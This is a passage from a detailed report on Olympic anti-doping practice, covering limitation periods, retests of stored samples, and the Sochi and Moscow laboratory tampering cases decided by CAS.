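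Finally, Carter said the IOC's delay had harmed his defence. The panel answered that the rules did not oblige the IOC to retest at all, let alone as soon as a new method became available. It accepted that he might struggle to trace the stimulant's source, but considered this an unavoidable result of a long limitation period.

That answer explains why the delay was lawful but doesn't show that it was harmless. Carter said the substance was now known to have contaminated many products. An athlete who hears about a positive test within weeks may still have the supplement and can send it for analysis. After eight years, the container is probably gone and the manufacturer may no longer exist.

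The lost evidence could not have changed the outcome of Carter's case, because only his Beijing result was at stake and whether he kept it did not depend on fault. Losing such evidence could matter a great deal to an athlete facing a ban, because under the 2027 Code most athletes who want to avoid or reduce a ban for lack of fault must show how the substance entered their body. The award gives little guidance on whether a panel should make this easier to show after a long delay.

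### The B bottle and the first negative result

Other Olympic athletes challenged the handling of their stored samples. Many of these cases involved turinabol, a steroid also known as dehydrochlormethyltestosterone.

CAS's *Tatyana Chernova v. IOC* (2017) describes a weakness in how the Beijing samples were handled. Nobody had individually resealed the opened A bottles or moved them in sealed containers, because the 2008 laboratory standard did not require it. The IOC therefore used what was left of each A sample only for screening. If a screening result was suspicious, the laboratory opened the B bottle, split the sample into two parts, B1 and B2, and used those for the full confirmation.

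Splitting the B sample avoided relying on the opened A bottle to prove a violation, but it meant that both parts of the confirmation came from one bottle. Analyzing B2 can reveal an error in the analysis of B1, but not contamination or tampering before the laboratory opened the B bottle, so the condition of the original B seal is crucial.

The 2027 standard still allows this approach. An organisation may use the A sample for the whole first analysis, for screening alone, or not at all. If it splits the B sample, the usual rules on witnesses apply when the bottle is opened, but the athlete has no right to attend the analysis of the first part, which serves as the A sample. The second part is resealed and frozen, and serves as the B sample.

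CAS's *Anna Chicherova v. IOC* records that Chicherova, a Russian high jumper, won bronze in Beijing and gave urine that night, and that the laboratory there did not report an adverse finding. Infobae's *The Appeal Filed by High Jumper Anna Chicherova Dismissed by CAS* (2017) reports that the retest found turinabol. Chicherova raised the question of whether the athlete must be present when the laboratory opens and splits the B bottle. CAS held that it was enough to send someone, even someone who was not formally a representative.

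The same panel ruled that a negative result is not a "decision", only a report of what one analysis found. Courts generally do not allow anyone to reopen a final decision without an appeal, so an athlete could otherwise have claimed that a clean test settled the matter. Under the ruling, the IOC did not need to appeal against the negative result, or reserve its rights, before testing the urine again eight years later. Together with the Carter award, this means that a negative test gives an athlete no lasting protection while the limitation period is running.

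Chicherova lost her appeal in October 2017. CAS also dismissed an appeal by the Uzbek wrestler Artur Taimazov, who had won gold in Beijing and whose sample contained turinabol and stanozolol, according to CAS's *Artur Taimazov and Tatyana Chernova / International Olympic Committee* (2017). CAS (2018) announced that it had dismissed three more appeals, by the Russians Ekaterina Gnidenko, Maria Abakumova and Tatyana Lebedeva. The IOC had pursued the retests in all these cases in time, whereas Andrianova won her appeal after a retest that came too late for the original deadline.

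### Whether ten years is the right limit

In *Prosecuting historic doping*, the lawyers Tim Meakin and Tim Walker called the extension to ten years a missed opportunity. They pointed out that some athletes protected by the limit may still be competing and benefiting from drugs they took long ago, while others may have become coaches or officials. The clean athletes who lost to them never learn that they were the best. Meakin and Walker acknowledged that a successful case cannot give those clean athletes the public recognition they missed at the time.

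A fixed limit also tells dopers how long they need to worry. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said in 2020 that storage meant cheats "cannot rest easy for a full decade". Without a limit, they would always have to worry about new tests. But the benefit of a longer limit depends on how often scientists develop useful methods more than ten years after athletes give samples. If most improvements come sooner, a longer limit would add cost and catch few more dopers.

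The best argument for a shorter limit is that delay favors the testers. A frozen sample can remain good evidence for years, and testing methods improve while it is in storage. Meanwhile, athletes lose the receipts, supplements and witnesses they need to explain a positive result. The longer the delay, the harder it is to tell an athlete who took a contaminated product from one who doped.

Abolishing the limit would make that problem worse. WADA would also have to change the rule that laboratories may keep identifiable samples for no more than ten years, and organisations would have to justify holding athletes' urine and personal data indefinitely.

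Article 17 of the Code sets the same ten-year limit for correcting results and banning athletes, but WADA could allow more time for correcting results. Losing evidence about fault does less harm when correcting results, because fault can affect the length of a ban but not whether an athlete keeps a result from the event where the sample was taken. However, with a longer limit, athletes would wait even longer to know whether their medals were safe.

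## Choosing which samples to retest, and what retests have found

Retests have exposed far more doping at the Beijing and London Olympics than tests did during the Games. According to the IOC's *Fight Against Doping* (2020), tests during the 2008 Beijing Games led to seven violations, and retests led to 65. For London in 2012, tests during the Games led to nine, and retests eventually led to 73. Most of the retest cases involved anabolic steroids that laboratories had learned to detect for longer after use. But the IOC and the ITA chose many of the samples because they thought doping was likely, so the results can't show how common doping was.

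### How the IOC and the ITA chose samples

The IOC (2017) preferred to keep many samples until close to the eight-year limit that then applied, to save urine for better tests. It hoped that tests for EPO-type drugs, blood transfusions and small peptide hormones would improve by then. It retested some samples earlier when it had both a promising new test and information about a particular group of athletes.

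Waiting to retest samples means dopers can keep competing. Before the 2016 Rio Games, the IOC retested samples from Beijing and London, partly to keep athletes who had doped there out of Rio. It started gathering intelligence in August 2015 and consulted WADA and the international federations. Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues report in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results* that the IOC concentrated on successful athletes and on sports and groups with a high risk of doping. In December 2016, the IOC also ordered an examination of all Russian athletes' samples from London, after an investigation commissioned by WADA found a centralised cover-up of doping in Russia.

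The ITA, which later took over the selection, uses similar criteria. Its *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* lists the risk of doping in particular sports and countries, information from investigations, and the "biological integrity" of the samples, meaning whether they were still fit to test.

The ITA (2023) divided the Rio retests into two phases. It first retested samples from athletes who were still competing, so that it could finish before the 2024 Paris Games. It planned the second phase for 2025, to leave time for any cases before the ten-year limit. Laboratory and sports experts also compared current methods with those the Rio laboratory used in 2016, because repeating the same analysis would probably have found little.

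The IOC had been much less thorough with the samples from Athens in 2004. DW's *Retests yes, but not really* (2012) reported that it had retested 110 of nearly 3,700, although WADA had recommended about three times as many. WADA's president, John Fahey, asked why anyone would keep samples for eight years and then not analyse them. The retests exposed five athletes, all medallists.

The IOC kept its plan for the Beijing and London retests secret because it said cheats could use it. The ITA published figures by sport and country for London only after the eight-year limit had passed, when they could no longer help anyone who had competed there. The figures could still help future dopers guess where retesting is less likely. For example, the IOC and the ITA retested 135 of the 138 available weightlifting samples, but only 8 of 103 from shooting.

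### How long-term metabolites exposed old steroid use

The body breaks a steroid down into several metabolites, which pass into the urine. Some are abundant but soon disappear, while others persist for weeks in tiny amounts. Laboratories need the persistent ones to catch people who have stopped taking a drug. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* (2025) explains that the best marker is usually the metabolite the body excretes for longest, even if it excretes more of another.

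In routine screening, laboratories look for compounds that scientists have already identified. In 2008 and 2012 they looked for the then known metabolites of stanozolol and turinabol, the two steroids involved in most of the later cases. An athlete could stop taking either drug before the Games, wait for those metabolites to clear, and test negative. The athlete's urine might still contain another metabolite that the laboratory did not know about or could not measure at such a low level.

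To find such a metabolite, scientists can give volunteers a dose of the drug and collect their urine for weeks. They look for compounds that remain after the known ones have gone, and work out their chemical structures. Laboratories can then add the new compounds to their screening.

Two discoveries helped the Beijing and London retests detect steroid use that the first tests had missed. In 2012 Sobolevsky and Rodchenkov described new long-term metabolites of turinabol. In 2013 Schänzer and colleagues used a more precise kind of mass spectrometry to detect stanozolol metabolites still attached to glucuronic acid, a sugar-like molecule that the body adds to help get rid of the drug. The turinabol paper appeared in the year of the London Games, but according to the ITA, the new steroid test was not yet available when the London laboratory first analysed the samples.

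*Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) reports that the detection window roughly doubled for some steroids. The paper bases this on studies of the steroids stanozolol and metandienone, so the change for turinabol may have been different.

To see whom a longer detection window catches, suppose that in 2012 laboratories could detect a steroid for 20 days after the last dose, and that by 2016 they could detect it for 40 days.

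| Days between the last dose and the sample | Result in 2012 | Retest in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Positive | Not needed |
| 30 | Negative | Positive |
| 50 | Negative | Negative |

The retest catches only athletes who stopped taking the drug between 20 and 40 days before giving the sample. They may have timed their last dose correctly for the test they expected. An athlete who stopped earlier, or used a drug whose test had not improved, would still escape detection.

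The drugs found fit this explanation. By mid-2020, retests of samples from Athens, Beijing and London had exposed 142 athletes. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues counted 100 detections of turinabol and 50 of stanozolol among them, together 79 per cent of all detections. Other steroids accounted for 21 detections and all other substances for 20. Some samples contained more than one drug.

### Results from Athens to Rio

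The table's totals for samples taken in Beijing and London come from the Congressional Research Service's *2016 Rio Games*, a briefing for the US Congress. The IOC rounds them to 4,800 and 5,000. The Rio total comes from Wassong's (2026) history of the IOC's anti-doping policy, *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*.

| Games | Samples taken | Samples retested | Violations from retests | Medals withdrawn after retests | Violations per 100 retested samples |
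|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens 2004 | Nearly 3,700 | 110 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Beijing 2008 | 4,770 | 1,053 | 65, including 5 from 2009 | 43 | 5.7 or 6.2 |
| London 2012 | 5,051 | 2,727 | 73 | 31 | 2.7 |
| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | Not published | 11 adverse findings, not all decided | No total published | Unknown |

The Beijing yield is 6.2 per cent (all 65 cases) if the 1,053 samples include the blood that the Lausanne laboratory retested for CERA in 2009, and 5.7 per cent (only the 60 cases from 2016) if they don't. The IOC does not say whether that blood is included.

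The lower figure is probably right. Kolliari-Turner's group reports that the laboratory tested all the stored serum for CERA, and Wassong counts 969 blood samples from Beijing. If the 1,053 included most of these, few urine samples would be left to account for the 60 later cases.

The Beijing medal total is the study's count from mid-2020, which counts a team medal once. The London total is the ITA's final figure. The ITA also reports that the IOC withdrew 31 London medals and reallocated 46. The second number can be higher because disqualifying a gold medallist can move the silver medallist up to gold, the bronze medallist to silver, and the fourth-placed athlete to bronze.

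The number of samples taken includes blood as well as urine. The available samples in the ITA's chart for London add up to about 4,000, close to Wassong's count of 4,005 urine samples, so the chart seems to leave out blood. If so, the IOC and the ITA retested about two-thirds of the London urine samples.

### Why the yield is not a rate of doping

The yield from retesting depends heavily on which samples the testers choose. By November 2017, the IOC had selected 584 London samples and counted 44 cases, a yield of 7.5 per cent. It listed another five cases separately because they came from targeted retests of Russian athletes' samples. By the end of the programme in 2020, the overall yield had fallen to 2.7 per cent. The last 2,143 samples added at most 29 cases, or about 1.4 per cent. All the samples came from the same Games, so a likely explanation for the fall is that the testers began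 with the riskiest ones.

The differences between sports are even larger. The next table uses the ITA's final figures for London.

| Sport | Samples available | Samples retested | Violations | Violations per 100 retested samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | 138 | 135 | 36 | 26.7 |
| Athletics | 673 | 540 | 28 | 5.2 |
| Wrestling | 132 | 123 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Cycling | 181 | 170 | 1 | 0.6 |
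| Aquatics | 591 | 483 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the ITA had retested only weightlifters, it could have reported a yield of 27 per cent for the same Games. The results also varied by country. Retests of 216 Russian samples led to 21 violations, while retests of 230 American samples led to none.

Even the weightlifting figure is not a rate of doping, although the testers retested nearly every available sample. Anti-doping organisations often choose to test medallists and athletes they suspect of doping, so the athletes sampled may not have been typical. Some athletes also give several samples at one Games, so there can be more samples than athletes.

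The figure can also be too low, because a retest misses drugs that left the body before the sample was taken or that laboratories still can't detect. The low yields for cycling and aquatics could mean that few of those athletes doped, or that they used drugs other than the steroids for which testing had improved most. Zero positives can be especially misleading. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues note that nobody tested positive at the 1980 Moscow Games, but a later unofficial analysis suggested that about 20 per cent of the athletes tested had probably used testosterone, for which no test existed at the time.

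### Olympic medals affected by doping

In their medal study, Kolliari-Turner and colleagues examined how often testers had caught doping medallists at the time and how often only later. They collected all the violations announced from IOC retests of Athens, Beijing and London samples, and combined them with a list by Olympic historians of other violations that had affected results at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. They left out cases overturned on appeal.

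They found 134 affected medals.

| How the violation came to light | Medals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| During the Games | 35 | 26% |
| IOC retests of samples from the Games | 76 | 57% |
| Later discovery of a violation committed before the Games | 23 | 17% |

One London gold medallist had both a positive retest and an earlier violation, and the table counts this medal under retests.

The 57 per cent share understates how much retests contributed once they became possible, because the study goes back to 1968 and the IOC has stored samples from every Games only since 2004. For Athens, Beijing and London, retests account for 76 of 105 affected medals, or 72 per cent. For Beijing and London alone, they account for 71 of 90, or 79 per cent.

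These are shares of detected violations only. The study does not include medallists whose doping has gone undetected, so it cannot be used to tell how many there were. The IOC also favoured successful athletes when it chose samples, which made retests more likely to catch a doped medallist than a doped athlete who finished twentieth.

For the 76 medals affected by retests, an average of 6.8 years passed between the end of the Games and the announcement of the violation. The IOC might have shortened this delay, since the key papers on turinabol and stanozolol appeared in 2012 and 2013 but most of the Beijing retests took place in 2016. Laboratories needed some of that time to validate the new methods, and some of the delay came from the IOC's decision to save urine.

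Weightlifting and athletics accounted for 84 per cent of the medals affected by retests. The separate weightlifting study found 61 lifters with violations from the Beijing and London retests, 34 of whom had won medals. The worst event was the men's 94-kilogram class in London, where eight lifters had violations, including all three medallists. Every lifter who represented Romania or Moldova in London had a positive retest.

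### The Rio retests

Samples from Rio have produced far fewer cases. The first, which the ITA announced in March 2024 in *olympic games rio 2016 re analysis*, concerned the cyclist Christos Volikakis and the drug LGD-4033, which builds muscle by acting on the same receptor as steroids. In July the ITA (2024) announced findings against two more athletes, neither of whom was due to compete in Paris.

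In January 2026 the ITA (2026) announced seven more, bringing the total to ten, and said the programme was nearly complete. According to the Ghanaian Times' *athletes fail re tests from rio 2016*, four of the seven samples contained metandienone, two turinabol and one ostarine, a drug similar to LGD-4033. One of the athletes was Aurimas Didzbalis, a Lithuanian weightlifter who won bronze. In March the ITA reported another metandienone finding, in a sample from an Egyptian weightlifter who finished fifth.

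That makes eleven adverse findings, but the ITA has not published a final total. The ITA gave July 2026 as the end of the limitation period, so the number of cases should not grow, although some may still be undecided. According to the ITA, the Anti-Doping Division of CAS disqualified the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov, who had finished 15th, in September in one of the January cases.

The Rio yield can't be calculated without the number of samples retested, which was still unavailable when Wassong wrote in 2026. The findings amount to 0.2 per cent of the samples taken in Rio, compared with violations in 1.4 per cent of those taken in London. This comparison is rough, because the ITA may have retested a smaller share of the Rio samples.

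The main reason for the difference is probably that the Rio laboratory already had the steroid test that led to most of the London cases, as the ITA pointed out when it launched the programme. The laboratory could catch athletes in 2016 who would have tested negative with the methods of 2012, so the retests could benefit only from improvements made since 2016. Athletes may also have changed their behaviour after hearing about the earlier retests, but the Rio figures don't distinguish that effect from the effect of better testing at the Games.

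The first analysis still missed some users of familiar drugs. Two of the January findings involved turinabol, even though it was the most common drug in the London retests. The ITA attributed most of that month's findings to new methods and greater sensitivity to steroid metabolites. Researchers are also still studying old steroids. According to the *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition*, Steff and colleagues recently gave men a single 10-milligram dose of metandienone and studied their urine for up to 60 days afterwards.

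### Medals and places that arrive years late

The IOC decides each case separately and reallocates a medal only after the disqualified athlete has exhausted every appeal, so the rightful winner may wait much longer than the average of 6.8 years. Some disqualified athletes don't return their medals when asked, so the IOC keeps a stock of blank ones. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues mention an athlete who received a gold medal in an airport food court, nine years after the event, from an official of the athlete's national Olympic committee. Since 2018 the IOC has let athletes choose among six settings for receiving their medals, including a ceremony at the next Olympics.

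A ceremony cannot replace the prize money, sponsorship or funding that an athlete might have received at the time, and some losses can't be corrected even symbolically. The Bulgarian sprinter Ivet Lalova, whose sample contained ostarine, reached the final of the women's 200 metres in Rio. The Australian Ella Nelson narrowly missed that final, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests*. The 200 metres was the only Olympic event of her career. The ITA can have Lalova's result disqualified, but that won't give Nelson the chance to run in the final.

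Dimeo and Møller, two critics of anti-doping cited in the medal study, argue that retests turn live sport into "meaningless spectacles" because nobody knows the real winners for up to ten years. They concede that reallocating medals can deliver justice if testers store and retest enough samples. Their complaint about the uncertainty is fair, but stopping retests would not make the original results right, and spectators would be less likely to learn that a result was wrong.

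Delay also weakens the punishment, because a ban has little effect on an athlete who has already retired. An athlete's death can prevent a case. One of the positive London samples came from the Russian wrestler Besik Kudukhov, who had died before the retest, so the IOC could not bring proceedings against him.

Retests may also have consequences for people other than the athletes who tested positive. In 2017 the International Weightlifting Federation suspended nine national federations for a year because each had at least three violations from the Beijing and London retests. Such a suspension puts pressure on officials who tolerated doping, but it can also harm current lifters who were children in 2008.

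### Telling old doping from accidental exposure

The improvements that expose old doping also make it easier to detect accidental exposure. A small amount of a long-term metabolite may be the last trace of a large dose taken weeks earlier, or it may come from a contaminated supplement or close contact with someone who uses the drug. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* notes that athletes have challenged findings of several drugs on these grounds.

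Thevis, Kuuranne and Geyer (2024), in *Annual Banned-Substance Review 17th Edition*, recommend retesting stored samples when a better method becomes available, but they warn that laboratories must also consider accidental exposure. One solution is to look for additional metabolites that disappear quickly. If a sample contains one of these, the athlete probably took in the drug recently, and a low level suggests a small dose. If it contains only the long-term metabolite, an older and larger dose becomes more plausible. The LGD-4033 study identified a minor metabolite that could indicate recent intake.

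An athlete usually needs more than a plausible explanation to avoid a ban. The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton tested positive in March 2024 for a metabolite of trenbolone, a steroid some farmers give to cattle. An American tribunal accepted that he had eaten contaminated oxtail and imposed no ban. WADA and World Athletics appealed, and CAS banned him for four years. In December 2026 WADA announced that the Swiss Federal Tribunal had dismissed his appeal, as 张 (2026) reported in *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld*.

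Knighton's sample was fresh, and he could still identify a particular meal, which would be much harder ten years later. Laboratories could reduce this unfairness by looking for short-lived metabolites whenever a retest finds only a trace, if enough urine remains and the metabolites have survived storage.

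## Protecting stored evidence from tampering: Sochi 2014 and the Moscow laboratory

A retest is useful only if the bottle still contains the urine the athlete gave and the laboratory's records are genuine. Russian officials and laboratory staff corrupted both. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, they replaced athletes' urine in bottles that were supposed to reveal any tampering. Five years later, WADA found that the data it had copied from the Moscow anti-doping laboratory had been altered shortly before and during the copying.

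### Two ways to hide a positive test

Grigory Rodchenkov, a former director of the Moscow laboratory, described the scheme to the New York Times and an American television channel in May 2016. WADA asked the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate. His first report, in July 2016, set out two methods, which CAS (2020) summarised in its award on the Moscow data.

The first method was to exchange samples. At night, staff in Sochi passed Russian athletes' bottles out of the secure part of the laboratory through a hole in the wall to the next room, where others replaced the urine with clean urine. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2018), a news website, reports the allegation that the clean urine came from a store in a building of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), 100 metres away. The laboratory could then analyse the returned bottles properly and truthfully report that they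 contained no drugs.

The Moscow laboratory also hid positive results without tampering with the urine. If the first screening suggested a drug, a liaison officer gave the bottle number to the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA), which supplied the athlete's name. A deputy sports minister then ordered the laboratory to "save" or "quarantine" the sample. For a saved sample, the laboratory stopped the analysis, reported a negative result to WADA's database and falsified its own records to match. Code numbers normally prevent a laboratory from favouring anyone, but they don't work if the agency that knows the names reveals them.

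McLaren concluded that the sports ministry had directed both methods with help from the FSB and the two laboratories. His second report, in December 2016, confirmed this and came with evidence about individual athletes. He never obtained the Moscow laboratory's server data or its stored samples, because Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious criminal cases, had sealed the storage area. A separate IOC commission under Samuel Schmid, a former president of Switzerland, also found systematic manipulation. The IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee in December 2017.

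### What the evidence could prove about one athlete

Rodchenkov could explain how the scheme worked, and he gave McLaren thousands of emails, spreadsheets and other documents. According to CAS, some of the emails confirmed that officials were protecting particular athletes. Such an email is good evidence of what officials intended, but it does not establish that they swapped a particular sample or that the athlete knew.

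Forensic experts also looked for scratches inside the bottle caps. Unusual scratches suggest that somebody forced a bottle open, but they don't show who did it or whether the athlete had agreed to it. Experts also need to compare the scratches carefully with the marks left by normal use.

Salt levels were more revealing. Doping control officers record the density of urine when they collect it, and a mismatch could have exposed the exchange, so the conspirators added salt to the clean urine to hide the difference. If a sample contains more salt than a human body can produce, someone has almost certainly tampered with it. A normal level proves much less, because some replacement urine might have needed little or no salt.

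DNA can identify whose urine is in the bottle. A mismatch would prove a substitution, but a match doesn't by itself show tampering, because an untouched sample would also match. A match becomes incriminating when the salt level is impossible for human urine, because the replacement urine must then have come from the athlete, who had probably provided it in advance for the swap.

### Why CAS annulled 28 sanctions

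The IOC decided that 43 Russian athletes had committed violations in Sochi, disqualified them and banned them from all future Olympics. All but one appealed. *Anti-Doping*, a CAS press release from 1 February 2018, gives the outcome of 39 appeals, which two panels heard together over six days in Geneva. Rodchenkov and McLaren testified.

The panels annulled 28 of the sanctions and restored those athletes' results. They confirmed violations by 11 other athletes but reduced their life bans to exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games in Pyeongchang. CAS postponed the three remaining cases, all involving biathletes.

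CAS explained the difference in a second press release, *Anti-Doping* (2018), when it published two of the full awards in April. One concerned the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov. His samples contained his own urine and a physiologically impossible level of salt, for which he had no plausible explanation. The panel inferred that he had given clean urine before the Games so that others could replace his real samples with it.

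The other award, *Legkov v. IOC*, concerned the cross-country skier Alexander Legkov. His samples also contained his own urine, but their salt level was possible in human urine. The panel held that the circumstantial evidence could not make up for the lack of direct evidence against him, and annulled his sanction.

Proof of a scheme was not enough to justify punishing an individual athlete. Suppose a panel knows that officials swapped the samples of 30 athletes in a team of 40, but not which 30. Each athlete is then 75 per cent likely to have had a sample swapped. If the panel punished all 40, it would punish ten whose samples had not been swapped. Some of the other 30 might not have known about the swap.

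The athletes' knowledge mattered because of the charge the IOC had to bring. Athletes are strictly liable for any banned drug in their samples, but in Sochi the drugs had been discarded with the original urine. The IOC instead accused the athletes of using a prohibited method. The 2014 Prohibited List included urine substitution among the prohibited methods, as CAS noted in a later award on the biathlete Olga Zaytseva. But the Zubkov panel required proof that the athlete had been personally and knowingly involved. Destroying the original samples had therefore also made the cases against the athletes harder to prove.

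WADA (2018) objected that all 39 athletes had been part of the Russian doping programme. The IOC complained that CAS had demanded more evidence than in earlier decisions and had not taken the proven manipulation into account in the 28 cases. CAS said it had applied the usual standard of proof, comfortable satisfaction, to a serious allegation. It also said that the panels' task was to decide individual cases, and that they had no mandate to rule on whether an organised scheme existed.

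The IOC was right that this standard is hard to meet when the accused's own side has destroyed the evidence. But a lower standard would have risked punishing any athlete whom officials had protected without asking them. The annulments mean that the IOC did not prove its case against the 28 athletes, not that they were clean.

Even after a violation was proven, the penalty was hard to enforce. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* reports that Zubkov refused to return his two gold medals after a Russian court held that the CAS decision was not valid in Russia.

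### How the Moscow laboratory's data changed

In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database for January 2012 to August 2015. It included suspicious screening results that the laboratory had neither confirmed nor reported. To tell real positives from false positives, WADA needed the instruments' original data and any remaining urine samples. Russian officials said the samples were potential evidence in a criminal investigation and could not leave the laboratory.

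In September 2018 WADA broke the deadlock by reinstating RUSADA, which it had declared non-compliant with the Code in 2015. In return, RUSADA and the sports ministry had to ensure that WADA received authentic data by the end of the year. Many criticised this as a surrender. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *CAS Decision outlines RUSADA’s control by the Russian State* (2021) argues that without the compromise WADA might never have obtained the data or discovered the changes. That seems right, although most of the changes happened after the deal, when the people in control of the data knew WADA would collect it.

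The laboratory's system administrator did not deny making changes. The table combines CAS's findings about them with the dates of WADA's visits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2018 | WADA makes a preparatory visit |
| 17 December 2018 | A WADA team travels to Moscow but cannot agree on terms of access. On the same day, the administrator deletes at least 450 backups of the database |
| 1–9 January 2019 | 19,982 files and folders disappear from the server and the laboratory's instruments |
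| 8 January 2019 | The administrator replaces the database with an older version and makes it look as if it had been there since 2015 |
| 10–17 January 2019 | WADA's team copies more than 23 terabytes of data |
| 16 January 2019 | The administrator wipes a disk on a second server while the copying is still under way |
| April 2019 | Russia sends WADA 2,262 stored samples |

The administrator repeatedly set the system clock back to 2015 before making changes, and afterwards deleted the records of the commands. On 8 January an attempt to restore the correct date used the wrong format, so the clock jumped to 1 August 2019.

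Some of the changes concealed doping. Investigators recovered and compared two deleted backups, from 6 and 9 January. Between those dates, someone had lowered a track and field athlete's recorded testosterone ratio to a level that would not arouse suspicion. The later backup was also missing the record of a skater's positive test for furosemide, a drug that can mask others, and the confirmation of a curler's abnormal testosterone ratio.

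Other changes created false evidence in the database's internal message system. Compared with the whistleblower's copy, the version WADA received had 3 rewritten messages and 10 new ones, and lacked 25 others. CAS called this manipulation "breathtaking in its audacity". The new text made it look as if Rodchenkov and a colleague had faked positive tests to extort money from athletes. WADA (2021) said the forgeries supported the Russian claim that the cover-up had been Rodchenkov's private business. The missing messages had incriminated another member of staff, who had testified against Rodchenkov.

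### How a copy held elsewhere exposed the changes

The whistleblower's copy made the differences easy to find, but RUSADA's forensic expert argued that nobody could verify it. If the whistleblower had forged the copy, the database in Moscow might have been genuine.

WADA's investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne answered this with traces from the Moscow server. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk until something else overwrites them. The scientists recovered fragments of the old database that contained the original wording of the three rewritten messages, exactly as in the whistleblower's copy. The rewritten messages also had out-of-order identification numbers, and the server had split longer messages between two places because they no longer fitted into the original space.

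CAS was therefore satisfied, even without the whistleblower's copy, that the three messages had been rewritten. Because the fragments matched the copy, CAS relied on the copy to establish the 10 insertions and 25 deletions. When WADA's lawyer asked RUSADA's expert how else text from the copy could have reached the deleted part of the Moscow disk, he had no explanation. The Investigative Committee had accused Rodchenkov of changing the data remotely, but the last recorded remote access was in June 2016, and the scientists concluded that the messages were changed between late November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

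RUSADA said the administrator had only been doing routine maintenance. Russian experts said he had deleted the 450 backups to free up space, but about 93 per cent of the disk was already empty. A technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign that the databases had been unstable. The administrator did not testify at the hearing, reportedly because of pneumonia, and the panel gave his written statement little weight.

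Confidentiality limited RUSADA's defence, much as it had Andrus Veerpalu's. WADA withheld from RUSADA two files in the whistleblower's copy because they might identify a confidential witness, and the panel refused to order their release. The panel found no unfairness because RUSADA had received the data on the messages and the manipulation could be proved without the copy. The same ruling would be harder to defend in a case that depended on the withheld files.

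### The ruling of December 2020

CAS ruled on 17 December 2020 that RUSADA had not complied with the Code. WADA had not accused RUSADA of altering the data, and state investigators had controlled the laboratory. But RUSADA was responsible for delivering authentic data, and CAS held that the agency could not escape that duty by blaming other public authorities. WADA had to prove its case only on a balance of probabilities, but the panel said the evidence would also have met a much stricter standard.

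WADA had asked for four years of consequences, but CAS imposed two. According to CAS (2020), Russian athletes could compete at the Olympics and world championships during that time only as neutrals, without their flag or anthem. RUSADA had to pay WADA 1.27 million US dollars towards the investigation, pay a fine, and help find the authentic data. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings as based on a "flawed and one-sided assessment of the facts", but did not appeal.

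The recovered data still led to many cases. The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) reports 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes in 22 sports, with four cases still undecided. Of the sanctions, 107 were in weightlifting and 93 in athletics. SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned* says that WADA had recovered large amounts of manipulated or deleted data. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport* says that the athletics cases also relied on whistleblowers' testimony.

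These cases show that old laboratory data can support a charge even if the laboratory never confirmed the result, although the charge may still fail. CAS's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Union Internationale de Pentathlon Moderne & Ilia Frolov* describes a sample that Frolov, a pentathlete, allegedly gave in August 2014. According to the charge, the Moscow laboratory's screening suggested three steroids, but the laboratory reported the sample as negative and someone later altered the data in his favour. His federation's panel cleared him in January 2024 because it found insufficient evidence for the specific charge. WADA appealed to CAS.

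### Which safeguards would have stopped which failure

Sochi and Moscow involved three different failures, and no single safeguard would have prevented them all.

| Safeguard | Swapped urine in Sochi | Hidden positives in Moscow | Altered data in Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger bottles | Might have prevented it | No help, as the laboratory could lie without swapping urine | No help |
| Moving samples abroad after the Games or after analysis | Too late to prevent it, but preserves evidence | Would have allowed retests | No help |
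| Sending B bottles abroad on the day of collection | Would have exposed it in a retest | Would have allowed retests | No help |
| Seizure by WADA without notice | Useful only before the swap | Would have allowed retests | Useful only before the changes |
| Copying raw data abroad as instruments produce it | No help, as the laboratory really did analyse clean urine | Would have exposed it | Would have exposed it and preserved the originals |

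Stronger bottles, the most obvious response to Sochi, have a poor record. The manufacturer introduced a new design in 2017, and in January 2018 WADA announced that it might not be secure either. The organisers in Pyeongchang used an earlier model. Any bottle has to withstand people who may have a whole night alone with it and help from a security service.

It is safer to send the B bottles abroad on the day of collection, so that the local laboratory has no opportunity to tamper with them. The Lausanne laboratory received the Sochi samples for long-term storage only after the Games, when the swaps had already taken place. The transfer still preserved the bottles, salt and DNA that investigators later examined. If the B bottles had left Russia on the day of collection, the Sochi laboratory could have swapped only the A samples, and a retest of the B samples would have found the original urine.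 The drawbacks are the cost of daily secure transport and that the B samples would have helped only if somebody chose to test them.

Where daily transport is impractical, people who do not answer to the host country could hold the keys to the store. They would need to control every way in and watch the store overnight, because a guard at the door would not have noticed the hole in the wall at Sochi. Independent custody also has to begin at collection, because an officer who is part of the scheme could seal the wrong urine in the bottle, and guarding the bottle afterwards would not correct that.

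Article 6.8 of the Code lets WADA seize samples and related data without notice. Surprise is essential because a warning gives a laboratory time to destroy evidence. In December 2014 WADA told the Moscow laboratory to keep its samples ahead of an inspection. WADA's Independent Commission, which investigated Russian athletics, found that the laboratory destroyed 1,417 of them before the inspectors arrived. An immediate seizure could have saved them. But the Code binds sports bodies and laboratories, and cannot make a state unlock a room that its criminal investigators have sealed, so WADA has to seize samples and data before the state intervenes.

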